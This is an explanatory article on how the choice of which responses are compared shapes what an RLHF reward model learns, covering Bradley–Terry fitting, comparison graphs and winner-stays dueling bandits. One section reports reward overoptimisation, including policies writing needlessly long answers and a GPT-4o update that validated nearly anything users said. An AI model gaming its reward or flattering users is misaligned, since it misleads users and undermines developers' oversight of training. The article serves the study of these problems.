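# How the choice of which responses to compare shapes what a reward model learns

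## Reward models and the choice of what to compare

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training a language model towards behaviour that people prefer but cannot write down as a formula. The reward model learns from comparisons in which a judge looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The judge may be a hired annotator, an ordinary user or a second language model. Developers fit the reward model to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones, and then train the language model to write responses with high scores.

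Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. OpenAI then applied it to general instructions in InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For mathematics and code, developers can now often use automatic checkers instead, but the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that these do not capture helpfulness, safety or tone. Developers of commercial products still use reward models fitted to comparisons in training. For example, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat model trained by reinforcement learning with such a reward model, which scores each response separately.

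Comparisons suit the task because a judge who could not say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can often say which of two answers is safer or more accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes this point. But each verdict covers only two of the enormous number of responses the language model could have written. The rule for choosing those two is the query scheme, and it limits which distinctions the reward model can learn.

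### From a prompt to a trained policy

Suppose a user writes, "I have had a headache for three days. What should I do?" The language model being trained, called the policy, is a distribution over responses, so it gives some answers often and others rarely. The table lists five possible answers, each with an invented "true" reward that represents how much a well-informed judge would value it. In practice, nobody observes these rewards.

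| Answer | What it contains | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis | Declares a migraine and recommends a leftover prescription drug | −4 |
| Refusal | Tells the user to see a doctor and nothing else | 0 |
| Plain advice | Recommends rest, fluids and a common painkiller | 1 |
| Advice with warnings | Adds signs that call for urgent care, such as fever with a stiff neck | 2 |
| Questions first | Asks about head injury, pregnancy and current medicines before advising | 3 |

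One pass of RLHF then runs as follows.

1. Developers take a prompt, here the headache question, from a large collection.
2. One or more language models write several responses to it, which form the candidate pool.
3. The query scheme picks two responses from the pool.
4. The judge chooses the better one, and developers store the prompt, the winner and the loser.
5. Developers fit the reward model to all the stored comparisons.
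6. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model, a fixed earlier version of itself.

Projects differ widely in how many of the possible pairs they use. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained on every pair within each ranking, which gives between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models answer each prompt but put only one of the 435 possible pairs into the data. After each batch they refit a reward model, and several of the query schemes they test use its estimates to pick the next pairs.

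Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, merges steps 5 and 6 by training the policy directly on the comparisons. It relies on the same statistical assumption as the longer method and also depends on which pairs the data contain.

### Turning verdicts into scores

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of one response beating another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

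P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Advice with warnings has a true reward of 2 and plain advice has a true reward of 1, so under the model, advice with warnings wins with probability σ(1), about 73 per cent. A response that asks questions first has a true reward of 3, so it would beat plain advice with probability σ(2), about 88 per cent.

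To fit the reward model, developers minimise a loss that is, for a single comparison,

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

If the reward model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69 whichever wins. The loss falls to 0.31 if the winner scores one point higher than the other answer, and rises to 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all stored comparisons.

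If we add 100 to every score, the two kinds of advice score 102 and 101. The difference is still 1, so the prediction is still 73 per cent and the loss is unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine the differences between scores but not their overall level. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that OpenAI set the level for InstructGPT by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by its labellers averaged zero. The size of a gap does have a meaning, because doubling every score would raise the prediction from 73 to 88 per cent.

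Because comparisons are relative, a win alone is weak evidence that an answer is good. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer shown may be wrong. If the misdiagnosis were compared only with worse answers, it would win every comparison in the data.

The model also treats all judges as one judge with random error, whereas Liu and colleagues stress that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. Those differences cause separate mistakes that a better choice of pairs would not remove.

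### The main query schemes

Some schemes compare an incumbent response with a series of challengers. In a winner-stays scheme, the winner of each comparison becomes the incumbent for the next. A standing-opponent scheme keeps the same incumbent whatever the results, often a response from the reference model. A best-of-batch scheme has a judge or an existing reward model pick the best of several candidates, then pairs it with one of the others. Random pairing draws two responses without regard to quality. An information-based scheme estimates how much a verdict on each available pair would reduce uncertainty about the rewards, and sends the judge the pair with the highest estimate.

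Much of the theory behind these rules comes from work on dueling bandits, sequential decision problems in which a learner picks two options at a time and sees only which one won. The usual aim is to find the best option or to limit regret, the cumulative shortfall from picking anything else. A learner with that aim can drop the misdiagnosis as soon as it is clearly not the best answer. A reward model, however, must keep scoring the misdiagnosis low for as long as the policy might produce it, and must rank the refusal against plain advice even though neither will rank first.

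### Three ways for behaviour to stay hidden

Some behaviour never enters the candidate pool. If the policy asks questions before answering only once in 10,000 responses, a pool of thirty has about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an example, and no rule for choosing within the pool can select a response that isn't there. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that sampling that relies on the policy's own randomness will leave much of the space of responses unexplored even after many samples. The remedy therefore has to change how responses are generated. To widen the pool, Melikidze and colleagues draw their 30 models from 12 families and give each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as honesty or helpfulness.

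Other behaviour appears in the pool but is never compared, because the query scheme doesn't select it. When a scheme selects one pair from a pool of thirty answers, the other 28 add nothing to the data. This is tolerable under random pairing, since each answer has a 1 in 15 chance of selection and a kind of answer that appears across many prompts will sometimes be selected. A rule that systematically favours certain answers can exclude the same kind every time. Suppose a scheme sends the judge only the two answers that the current reward model rates highest. If that model underrates refusals, they will not appear in the comparisons, and no judgement will correct their low scores.

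Even when the judge sees a behaviour, the comparisons it appears in may reveal little about it. Suppose each answer is compared only with the misdiagnosis. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the misdiagnosis would beat advice with warnings about 25 times in 10,000 and questions first about 9 times in 10,000. Because both answers nearly always win, it would take roughly ten thousand judgements of each to tell reliably which is better, while a few dozen direct comparisons between them would be enough. A comparison this one-sided is saturated, meaning that it shows which answer is better but almost nothing about by how much. In the formula that Liu and colleagues give, the information from a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a given side wins. That quantity is about 0.0025 for advice with warnings against the misdiagnosis, a hundredth of the 0.25 for an even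 match.

Chen and colleagues object to training schemes that draw the second response from the reference model. Once the policy has improved, its answers nearly always win, even the mediocre ones, so the comparisons give little guidance on how to improve further. But if the two answers are too alike, the labels may become noisy and expensive, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*.

### When a gap becomes an error

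Gaps in a reward model's data do more harm when developers use the model to train a policy than when they only use it to score responses like those in the data. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of any response that scores well, whether the score is based on a thousand verdicts or extrapolated from a few. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can therefore be accurate on average over the compared responses and still produce a bad policy, because optimisation concentrates on the responses that the model overrates. As the policy changes, it may also produce responses that were rare or absent among those the judge compared.

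Suppose the compared answers in the headache example contained between zero and three warning signs, and each additional sign made an answer more likely to win. A reward model might reasonably add half a point per sign. By the same rule, an answer with twenty signs earns ten points, and training will push the policy in that direction, even though the data included no answers with that many and a worried reader could no longer find the sign that matters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example of the same mechanism and report that, in other experiments with InstructGPT's setting, they had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

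Overoptimisation means training a policy on a learned reward to the point where the learned score still rises but true quality stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a stricter definition that requires true reward to fall as learned reward rises, while *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes the stall before the decline.

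Some commercial models have learned to follow rewards their makers did not intend. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, because a reward signal for the "Nerdy" personality favoured creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions. According to *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI removed the signal from training. Such problems may not be visible during training. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert recalls an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model validate nearly anything users told it, although the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics. Neither case is evidence about pair selection in particular, since a reward can go wrong for other reasons.

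A gap in the comparisons does not have to end this way, because a neural reward model computes scores from features that responses share instead of storing a separate score for each response. In the simplified form that Liu and colleagues use, the network turns a prompt and response into a long list of features (4,096 numbers in one 7-billion-parameter model), and the score is a weighted sum of them. A verdict on one pair changes the weights, which changes the score of every response that shares the affected features. For example, the reward model may never have seen an answer that asks about current medicines in response to a headache question. It may still score that answer correctly if judges preferred answers that asked about medicines when the questions were about back pain and insomnia.

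Aouad and colleagues analyse the opposite extreme, a model in which the rewards of different responses are independent draws from the same bell curve. Comparing two responses therefore gives no information about any others, and the best estimate for a response that was never compared is the average. With M comparisons, of which a fraction p concerns responses relevant to a given prompt, they prove that no policy can beat one that ignores the data by more than √(2 log(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations of reward. This limit rises slowly, from about 3.9 when pM is 1,000 to about 4.9 when pM is 100,000. They conclude that developers should let a policy's distance from its starting point grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their proof assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose the pairs. Random pairing meets that condition, but winner-stays and other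 adaptive schemes do not, because the result of each comparison influences which pair comes next.

What a reward model learns from comparing some language-model responses transfers only partly to others, and how much transfers can vary by feature. The common precaution is to compare responses from the model being trained or from closely related models. Lambert explains that models have different writing habits, so comparing a closely related model's responses makes the reward model more robust on the responses it will score during optimisation. This protection weakens as training makes the policy less like the version that wrote the compared responses.

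## What a set of comparisons can and cannot identify

The choice of pairs to compare puts some limits on what a reward model can learn, and collecting more verdicts on the same pairs does not remove them. These limits are easiest to see in a simplified model that learns a separate score for each response and ignores any features the responses share. What this model can learn depends on the comparison graph, which has a node for each response and an edge between any two that a judge has compared. Much of the theory concerns settings such as sports leagues and consumer surveys, where each option takes part in many comparisons. In the data for real reward models, each response appears in far fewer comparisons, and the models have to rely on shared features.

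### Separate parts of the graph

Suppose judges repeatedly compare the refusal with the misdiagnosis from the headache example. Separately, they compare the three useful answers (plain advice, advice with warnings, and questions first) with one another. The graph then has two parts with no edge between them. The verdicts show that the refusal is 4 points better than the misdiagnosis and that the useful answers are 1 point apart.

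A reward model with the true rewards fits these verdicts, but so does one that adds 10 points to both the misdiagnosis and the refusal, which then score 6 and 10. The extra points don't change the difference between any two responses in the same part, so the model's predictions about the data and its loss stay the same. But the misdiagnosis now outranks all three useful answers, the best of which scores 3. Judges can rule out the second model only by comparing a response from one part with a response from the other, such as the refusal with plain advice.

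Since judges usually compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt's answers form at least one separate part of the graph. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that shifting all the scores for one prompt by the same amount leaves every preference probability unchanged. This does little harm in policy training, because the policy chooses among answers to one prompt at a time. It would matter to a developer who used the scores to find the prompts the policy answers worst. A split among the answers to a single prompt is more serious, because the policy has to choose between answers on either side of the split.

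Even a connected graph does not guarantee usable scores. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) cites a condition that Ford proved in 1957. If each comparison is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, the best-fitting scores are finite and unique, apart from their overall level, only when a path of arrows leads from every option to every other. If the misdiagnosis has lost all its comparisons, no arrow leaves it, and lowering its score always improves the fit. An option 5 points worse than its only opponent has about a 51 per cent chance of losing 100 comparisons out of 100. Developers can keep its score finite by stopping training early or penalising large weights, but the size of the gap then depends on those settings as well as on the verdicts.

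### How the shape of the graph affects error

If the graph is connected and the Bradley–Terry model holds, enough verdicts on each edge will identify every difference in reward. The number needed depends on the graph's shape. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies this with the graph Laplacian, a matrix L with a row and a column for each option. The diagonal entry for an option is the share of all comparisons that include it. The entry for two different options is minus the share of all comparisons that are between them.

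The matrix is useful because of one calculation. Let e be the list of errors in the estimated scores, so that eᵢ is the amount by which option i scores too high. Then

eᵀLe = the average of (eᵢ − eⱼ)² over all comparisons,

where i and j are the two options in each comparison. When this number is small, the errors barely affect predictions about the compared pairs, so the verdicts give little evidence against them. It is zero if every score is too high by the same amount, which is harmless. It is also zero if all the scores in one separate part of the graph are too high by the same amount, which is the problem with the misdiagnosis above.

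Suppose thirty answers are arranged in a line, judges compare only neighbours, and the reward model's errors rise by 0.1 from each answer to the next. The average squared difference in error between compared answers is only 0.01, although the errors at the two ends differ by 2.9. If judges compared every pair equally often, the average would be 1.55, and the same errors would be far easier to detect.

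The second-smallest eigenvalue of L, written λ₂, measures how easily the comparisons can be used to detect the hardest-to-detect pattern of errors in the scores, other than adding the same amount to every score. Shah and colleagues assume that the pairs are fixed in advance and that rewards lie within a known range. For K options and N comparisons, they prove that fitting by maximum likelihood, which minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, gives a total squared error of at most a constant times K/(λ₂N). No method on any graph can do better than a constant times K²/N in the worst case. The table applies their results to three graphs, omitting the constants.

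| Graph | What judges compare | λ₂ | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every pair | 2/(K−1) | K²/N |
| Star | Every option with one incumbent | 1/(K−1) | K²/N |
| Path | Each option with the next in a line | about π²/K³ | between K³/N and K⁴/N |

Held-out comparisons may not reveal the difference between a path and a complete graph. When Shah and colleagues measure error by eᵀLe, which counts only errors in the differences between compared options, the error is of order K/N on any connected graph. A developer who tests a reward model on new verdicts about the same kinds of pairs may therefore see similar accuracy from both graphs, even though the path gives much less accurate score differences for options far apart on it.

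In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) use an analogy with electrical circuits to measure more exactly how the choice of comparisons affects error. They treat each edge as a resistor and use the resistance between two options to measure how uncertain their difference is. Resistances add along a chain of edges, while additional routes between two options reduce the total. They prove that, with many comparisons on each edge, the relative error in the estimated qualities scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, and that no algorithm can do much better.

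Suppose a developer has 30 evenly matched answers and can collect 8,700 comparisons. Because the answers are evenly matched, comparing one pair n times estimates the difference between them with variance 4/n.

- On the complete graph, each of the 435 pairs gets 20 comparisons. Any two answers also have indirect routes through the other 28, so the variance of their estimated difference is about 0.013.
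- On the star, each of the 29 edges gets 300 comparisons. Two challengers are two edges apart, so the variance is 8/300, about 0.027.
- On the path, each edge also gets 300 comparisons, but two answers are on average about ten edges apart. The average variance is about 0.14, and it reaches 0.39 for the answers at the ends.

The next table gives the average variance over all pairs, relative to a complete graph with the same total number of evenly matched comparisons.

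| Graph | 5 options | 30 options | 300 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Star | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Path | 2.0 | 10.3 | 100.3 |

The star therefore never needs more than twice as many comparisons as the complete graph to reach the same accuracy when the options are evenly matched, while the path's relative disadvantage grows with the number of options. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, the complete graph and the star also had the lowest errors. The path and the barbell did badly. A barbell has two groups, with every pair compared inside each group but only one pair compared across them. A developer could produce one by comparing short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones, with a single mixed pair. Almost all the verdicts would then be about differences within a group, and the estimated gap between short and long answers would depend on that one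 pair.

Judges do not need to compare every pair to avoid these problems. Shah and colleagues show that some graphs in which each option has only a few opponents have an estimation error within a constant factor of the complete graph's, as long as no large group is nearly cut off from the rest. Han and colleagues show that for random graphs, the largest error shrinks to zero as the number of options K grows, provided that every pair has at least some minimum chance of selection and that this minimum times K grows faster than (log K)². Above that minimum, some pairs can be far more likely to be selected than others.

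### Saturation

The star needs only twice as many comparisons as the complete graph for the same precision if the incumbent is about as good as its challengers. But an incumbent that has won many comparisons is usually better than its challengers, and the information in each comparison, p(1 − p), falls quickly as the gap in reward grows.

| Gap in reward | Chance that the better answer wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed to match one even comparison |
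|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 101 |

Han and colleagues treat the comparisons as an electrical network. An edge with n comparisons has resistance 1/(n·p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one of its two options is preferred to the other. With enough data, the resistance between two options gives the variance of their estimated difference.

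Suppose two losing answers lie 5 and 4 points below the incumbent, so the true gap between them is 1 point, and judges compare each loser with the incumbent n times. At a gap of 5 points, each comparison provides 0.00665 units of information, so those n comparisons add 1/(0.00665n), or about 150/n, to the variance of the estimated difference between the losers. The comparisons at a gap of 4 points add about 57/n, which brings the variance to about 207/n.

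If judges compare the losers directly n times, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time. Each comparison provides information of 0.197, so the variance is about 5.1/n, which is smaller than the variance through the incumbent by a factor of about 41. With n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.07 points from the direct comparison and 0.46 points through the incumbent. The route through the incumbent also takes 2,000 verdicts instead of 1,000, so for the same number of verdicts the variances differ by a factor of about 82.

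The results for the three graphs do not show this effect because they hold for a fixed range of rewards. The constants omitted from these results depend on that range, and in the bounds of Han and colleagues the constants grow exponentially with it.

Large gaps can even make a path better than a star. Take four answers with rewards of 0, −2, −4 and −6, and give each graph three edges with n comparisons per edge. With a star centred on the best answer, the estimated difference between the two worst answers has a variance of about 462/n. With a path that links each answer to the next best, the variance is about 9.5/n. The path also estimates the gap between the best and worst answers more precisely, with a variance of about 29/n against 405/n, because three moderately uneven comparisons provide more information than one whose result is almost certain. But choosing this path requires a rough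 idea of the order before judging begins, and a path in a random order would lose much of the advantage.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how the choice of incumbent affects a ranking of 22 language models. Judge models compared the responses of every pair of language models on 750 prompts. The researchers then tried each of the 22 as the incumbent and checked how closely comparisons with that model alone reproduced the full ranking. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, comparisons with the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B worked best, putting about 5 of the 231 pairs of models in a different order from the full ranking. Comparisons with o3, the strongest model, worked worst, with about 21 pairs in a different order. On roughly 500 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those verdicts contained no information about which of the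 others was better. Very weak models also made poor incumbents.

The researchers used the same number of comparisons for every choice of opponent, so the amount of data cannot explain the result. But they ranked whole language models, each with hundreds of verdicts, whereas a reward model usually has to score single responses with far fewer verdicts on each.

### What depends on the Bradley–Terry formula

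When judges have compared two losers only with the incumbent, the estimated gap between them depends on an assumption about how win rates combine. The Bradley–Terry model converts each loser's win rate against the incumbent into a distance below it, then subtracts one distance from the other. In *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) ask what the data can identify under weaker assumptions.

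Their main assumption is strong stochastic transitivity: the options have a true order, and a better option beats any given opponent at least as often as a worse option does. They also study a special case, noisy sorting, in which the better option wins with the same probability in every comparison, however large the gap. Suppose that K options include a set of α that judges never compare with one another. For noisy sorting, they prove that the average squared error in the estimated win probabilities is, in the worst case, at least

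α(α − 1) / 4K²,

however many verdicts judges give on each edge.

In a star, judges never compare the K − 1 challengers with one another. With 30 options the bound is 0.226, and as the number of options grows it approaches 0.25, the error from guessing 50 per cent for every pair if the better option always won. For a path, where every second option can belong to the set, the bound is close to 1/16. For a complete graph, where α is 1, it is zero.

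The proof takes the α options that were never compared with one another, places them side by side in the true ranking, and then reverses their order. Any comparison in the data includes at most one of these options, and any option compared with one of them ranks above or below the whole group. The reversal therefore leaves the predicted probability of every observed verdict unchanged, although it changes which option is ranked higher in every pair within the group. No amount of data on the pairs already compared can distinguish the two orders.

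Randomly assigning options to places in the graph helps with some graphs but not with the star. Pananjady and colleagues show that random assignment makes accurate estimation possible even when the options are split into two large groups, with every pair compared within each group and no pairs compared across groups. Each group then contains a representative sample of the options, so an option's win rate within its group indicates its place in the full ranking. In a star, each challenger still has only one opponent, and the error does not shrink to zero as the number of options grows.

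Noisy sorting is an extreme assumption, because real judges tend to see large differences more easily. Under strong stochastic transitivity in general, if two losers have different win rates against the incumbent, the one with the higher rate must be better, but the rates do not determine exactly how often it would beat the other. In the earlier example, the incumbent beats the losers 98.2 and 99.3 per cent of the time, so the better loser could beat the worse one anywhere between 50 and 99.3 per cent of the time. Bradley–Terry gives 73 per cent.

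With saturated comparisons, a small departure from the Bradley–Terry formula can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the judge follows the formula but accidentally records the wrong winner 1 per cent of the time. The losers' win rates against the incumbent rise from 0.67 and 1.80 per cent to 1.66 and 2.76 per cent. A reward model that doesn't allow for these errors would estimate the gap between the losers at 0.52 points instead of 1, however many verdicts it had. From direct comparisons between the losers with the same error rate, it would estimate 0.98.

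If the Bradley–Terry model can't match the judges' true preferences, the learned scores depend on how the compared pairs are chosen, even with unlimited data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to those preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data, so pairs that judges never compare have no weight.

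Suppose a judge ranks answers that ask questions first above advice with warnings, and both above plain advice. In any pair, the judge picks the higher-ranked answer 73 per cent of the time, however far apart the two are. The table gives the scores a reward model would learn from unlimited verdicts under three ways of choosing which pairs to compare, with plain advice set to zero.

| Pairs that the judge compares | Questions first | Advice with warnings | Predicted chance that advice with warnings beats plain advice |
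|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the ranking | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Questions first with each of the others | 1.0 | 0 | 50% |
| All three pairs equally often | 1.4 | 0.7 | 66% |

Comparing the other two answers only with the best one gives them the same score, even though the judge prefers one of them to the other almost three times out of four. Comparing only neighbours in the ranking gets that pair right but overstates the gap between the best and worst answers, predicting that the judge will prefer the best 88 per cent of the time instead of 73. Comparing every pair spreads the error across all three pairs.

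### Shared features as edges

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts typical RLHF datasets with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare language models, which had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. A typical reward-model dataset has about N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response appears once and the comparison graph consists of isolated pairs. If reward models learned a separate score for each response, such a dataset would identify only the score gap within each pair and could not rank responses from different pairs.

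Features connect these pairs. Write a linear reward model's weighted sum as r = θ·φ, where φ is the list of features and θ the list of weights. When a judge compares A with B, the predicted result depends only on θ·(φ(A) − φ(B)), so each comparison provides evidence about the weights along the difference between the two feature lists. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, collect these differences in the matrix

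Σ = the average of (φ(A) − φ(B))(φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ over all comparisons.

If every response has one feature that no other response shares, Σ is exactly the graph Laplacian. When responses share features, the differences act as edges between kinds of behaviour, and the number of comparisons needed depends on the number of features rather than the number of responses. A dataset may need only a few thousand suitably varied comparisons to determine every difference between the weights of 4,096 features, even if the policy can write billions of responses.

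For example, suppose judges compare headache answers that differ only in whether they list warning signs, and back-pain answers that differ only in whether they ask about current medicines. The two pairs share no prompt or response, but together they still determine the weights of both features, so the model can rank a headache answer that lists warning signs against one that asks about medicines. This works only if each feature has the same value to a reader in both settings.

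Comparisons cannot identify the weight of a feature that never differs between the compared answers. If every answer in the data is polite, politeness cancels out of every comparison, and its learned weight depends on the network's starting point and how developers train it. If a policy later becomes rude, its score may fall, rise or stay the same. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned scores allow meaningful comparisons only between items or features that are connected by similar training comparisons.

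Features that always change together are just as hard to separate. Suppose every additional warning sign makes an answer 20 words longer, and the sign and those words together raise the reward by half a point. The verdicts determine the weight of a sign plus 20 times the weight of a word, but not either weight alone. The model could give half a point per sign and nothing for length, or nothing per sign and 0.025 points per word, and fit the data equally well. But for an answer with 400 extra words and no warning signs, the first choice adds nothing and the second adds 10 points. Separating the features would require judges to compare answers that differ in length but contain the same number of signs.

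Sharing features does not remove saturation either. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) shows that the information in a comparison under a linear model is the matrix of feature differences multiplied by p(1 − p). The most useful pairs therefore have very different features but fairly similar rewards. These two requirements can conflict, because answers that differ in many ways often differ in quality too. If the misdiagnosis is the only answer in the data that recommends a prescription drug, every comparison that reveals the value of that feature may also be lopsided.

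Comparing answers to different prompts is one way to add edges, and it can reveal the value of features that are the same in every answer to a given prompt. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt, and Shen and colleagues found in experiments that cross-prompt comparisons made labelling more efficient. Sun and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how rewards vary, that cross-prompt pairs have larger reward gaps on average, so judges label more of them correctly. But labels that are easier to get right can be less informative, and judges may find it hard to compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as headache advice and a recipe.

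These results assume known, fixed features, whereas a neural reward model usually learns its features from the same comparisons. If the network represents warning signs and alarming language similarly, comparisons that favor answers with warning signs will also raise the scores of alarming answers. The linear analysis can show which combinations of existing features the data leave undetermined, but it cannot detect a missing feature.

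Undetermined weights are especially harmful when a policy is chosen to maximise the fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that there is a problem with four possible responses where choosing the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, however many comparisons the data contain. They also analyse a pessimistic method, which lowers a policy's estimated reward more when the compared differences cover the features of its responses less well. On the same problem, the pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

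Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. The similarity is only approximate, because the penalty depends on how likely the reference model is to write a response, not on whether judges compared answers that differed in the relevant features. If the reference model writes long answers with many warning signs, the policy can write them with little penalty even though the comparisons never separated the effect of length from the effect of content.

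## Winner-stays tournaments and other searches for the best option

A winner-stays scheme compares each new option with the current winner. Researchers who study dueling bandits have proved how quickly such schemes find the best option on a fixed list. The schemes are fast largely because they avoid comparing losing options with each other, but a reward model needs some of those comparisons to score poor responses correctly.

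### The best option and two kinds of regret

*Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) defines the best option as the Condorcet winner, which beats every other option more than half the time. The definition doesn't restrict how the other options fare against one another.

Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, give an extreme example in which option 1 wins 50.1 per cent of its duels with each of the others, and option 2 loses to option 1 but wins every duel with the rest. Option 1 is the Condorcet winner, while option 2 is the Borda winner, the option with the highest average win rate. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, prefer the Condorcet winner because users would choose it in a direct comparison, so they consider the two options' results against the others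 irrelevant. Those results matter a great deal for a reward model. Every other option wins 49.9 per cent of its duels with option 1, so a model trained only on those duels would score option 2 no higher than the options it always beats.

Dueling-bandit algorithms usually try to keep regret low, and Chen and Frazier use two versions of it. Weak regret rises by 1 whenever a duel leaves out the Condorcet winner, while strong regret rises by 1 unless the Condorcet winner is on both sides. Weak regret suits a food-delivery app that shows a user two restaurants, because the user is satisfied if either is their favourite. Strong regret suits a search engine that mixes results from two ranking algorithms, because the user is best served when all the results come from the better one. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) also recommends weak regret when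 the worse option in a pair does no significant harm.

Under these definitions, weak regret is the number of duels between two losers. An algorithm with low weak regret therefore rarely compares two losers.

### How Winner Stays works

Chen and Frazier's Winner Stays algorithm tracks each option's wins minus its losses.

1. It picks the option with the highest counter.
2. It picks the option with the next highest counter as the opponent.
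3. If counters are tied, it prefers an option from the previous duel and otherwise chooses at random.

After the duel, the winner's counter rises by 1 and the loser's falls by 1. The table shows how a first round might go with the five answers to the headache question.

| Duel | Pair | Winner | Questions first | Warnings | Plain advice | Refusal | Misdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain advice, refusal | Plain advice | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
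| 2 | Plain advice, questions first | Questions first | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Plain advice, questions first | Questions first | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | Questions first, misdiagnosis | Questions first | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | Questions first, warnings | Warnings | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | Questions first, warnings | Questions first | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | Questions first, warnings | Questions first | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

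Chen and Frazier call a run of duels between the same two options an iteration. Duels 2 and 3 form one iteration, and duels 5 to 7 form another. The winner of an iteration becomes the incumbent and meets an option that has not yet appeared in the round. The loser's counter is lower than those of the options still waiting, so the algorithm will not pick it again until they have all had a turn. A round with K options therefore has K − 1 iterations. In this round, only duel 1 is between two losers, so the weak regret is 1. The strong regret is 7.

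The counters carry over to the next round, which gives the incumbent an advantage. Questions first now has a counter of 4 and each challenger has −1. A challenger drops out once it has lost one more duel than it has won, but it must win six more than it loses to take over. With five options, this margin rises by five each round, so a run of lucky wins becomes less likely each time to displace a good incumbent.

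A later variant in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) sends each loser to the back of a queue. The first option to reach a set number of wins takes the match, and that number rises as the incumbent's winning streak grows.

### Why weak regret stays constant

Suppose the better option in any pair wins with probability at least p. If the Condorcet winner fails to win round ℓ, its counter must have fallen to −ℓ. But each of its duels is more likely to raise the counter than to lower it, and Chen and Frazier show that the chance of such a fall is at most

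((1 − p)/p)^ℓ.

With p = 0.8, the limit is 25 per cent for the first round, about 6 per cent for the second and less than one in a million for the tenth. A mistake in a later round can take more duels to correct, because the counters are further apart, but the number of duels needed grows only in proportion to the number of rounds, while the chance of a mistake shrinks much faster. The expected number of duels between losers therefore stays below a fixed number, however long the algorithm runs.

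The table gives the order of growth of Chen and Frazier's bounds for K options and T duels. The bounds on strong regret apply to a second version of the algorithm.

| Assumption about the options | Weak regret | Strong regret |
|---|---|---|
| They have a complete order from best to worst | K log K | K log K + K log T |
| There is a Condorcet winner, but the losers may have no order | K² | K² + K log T |

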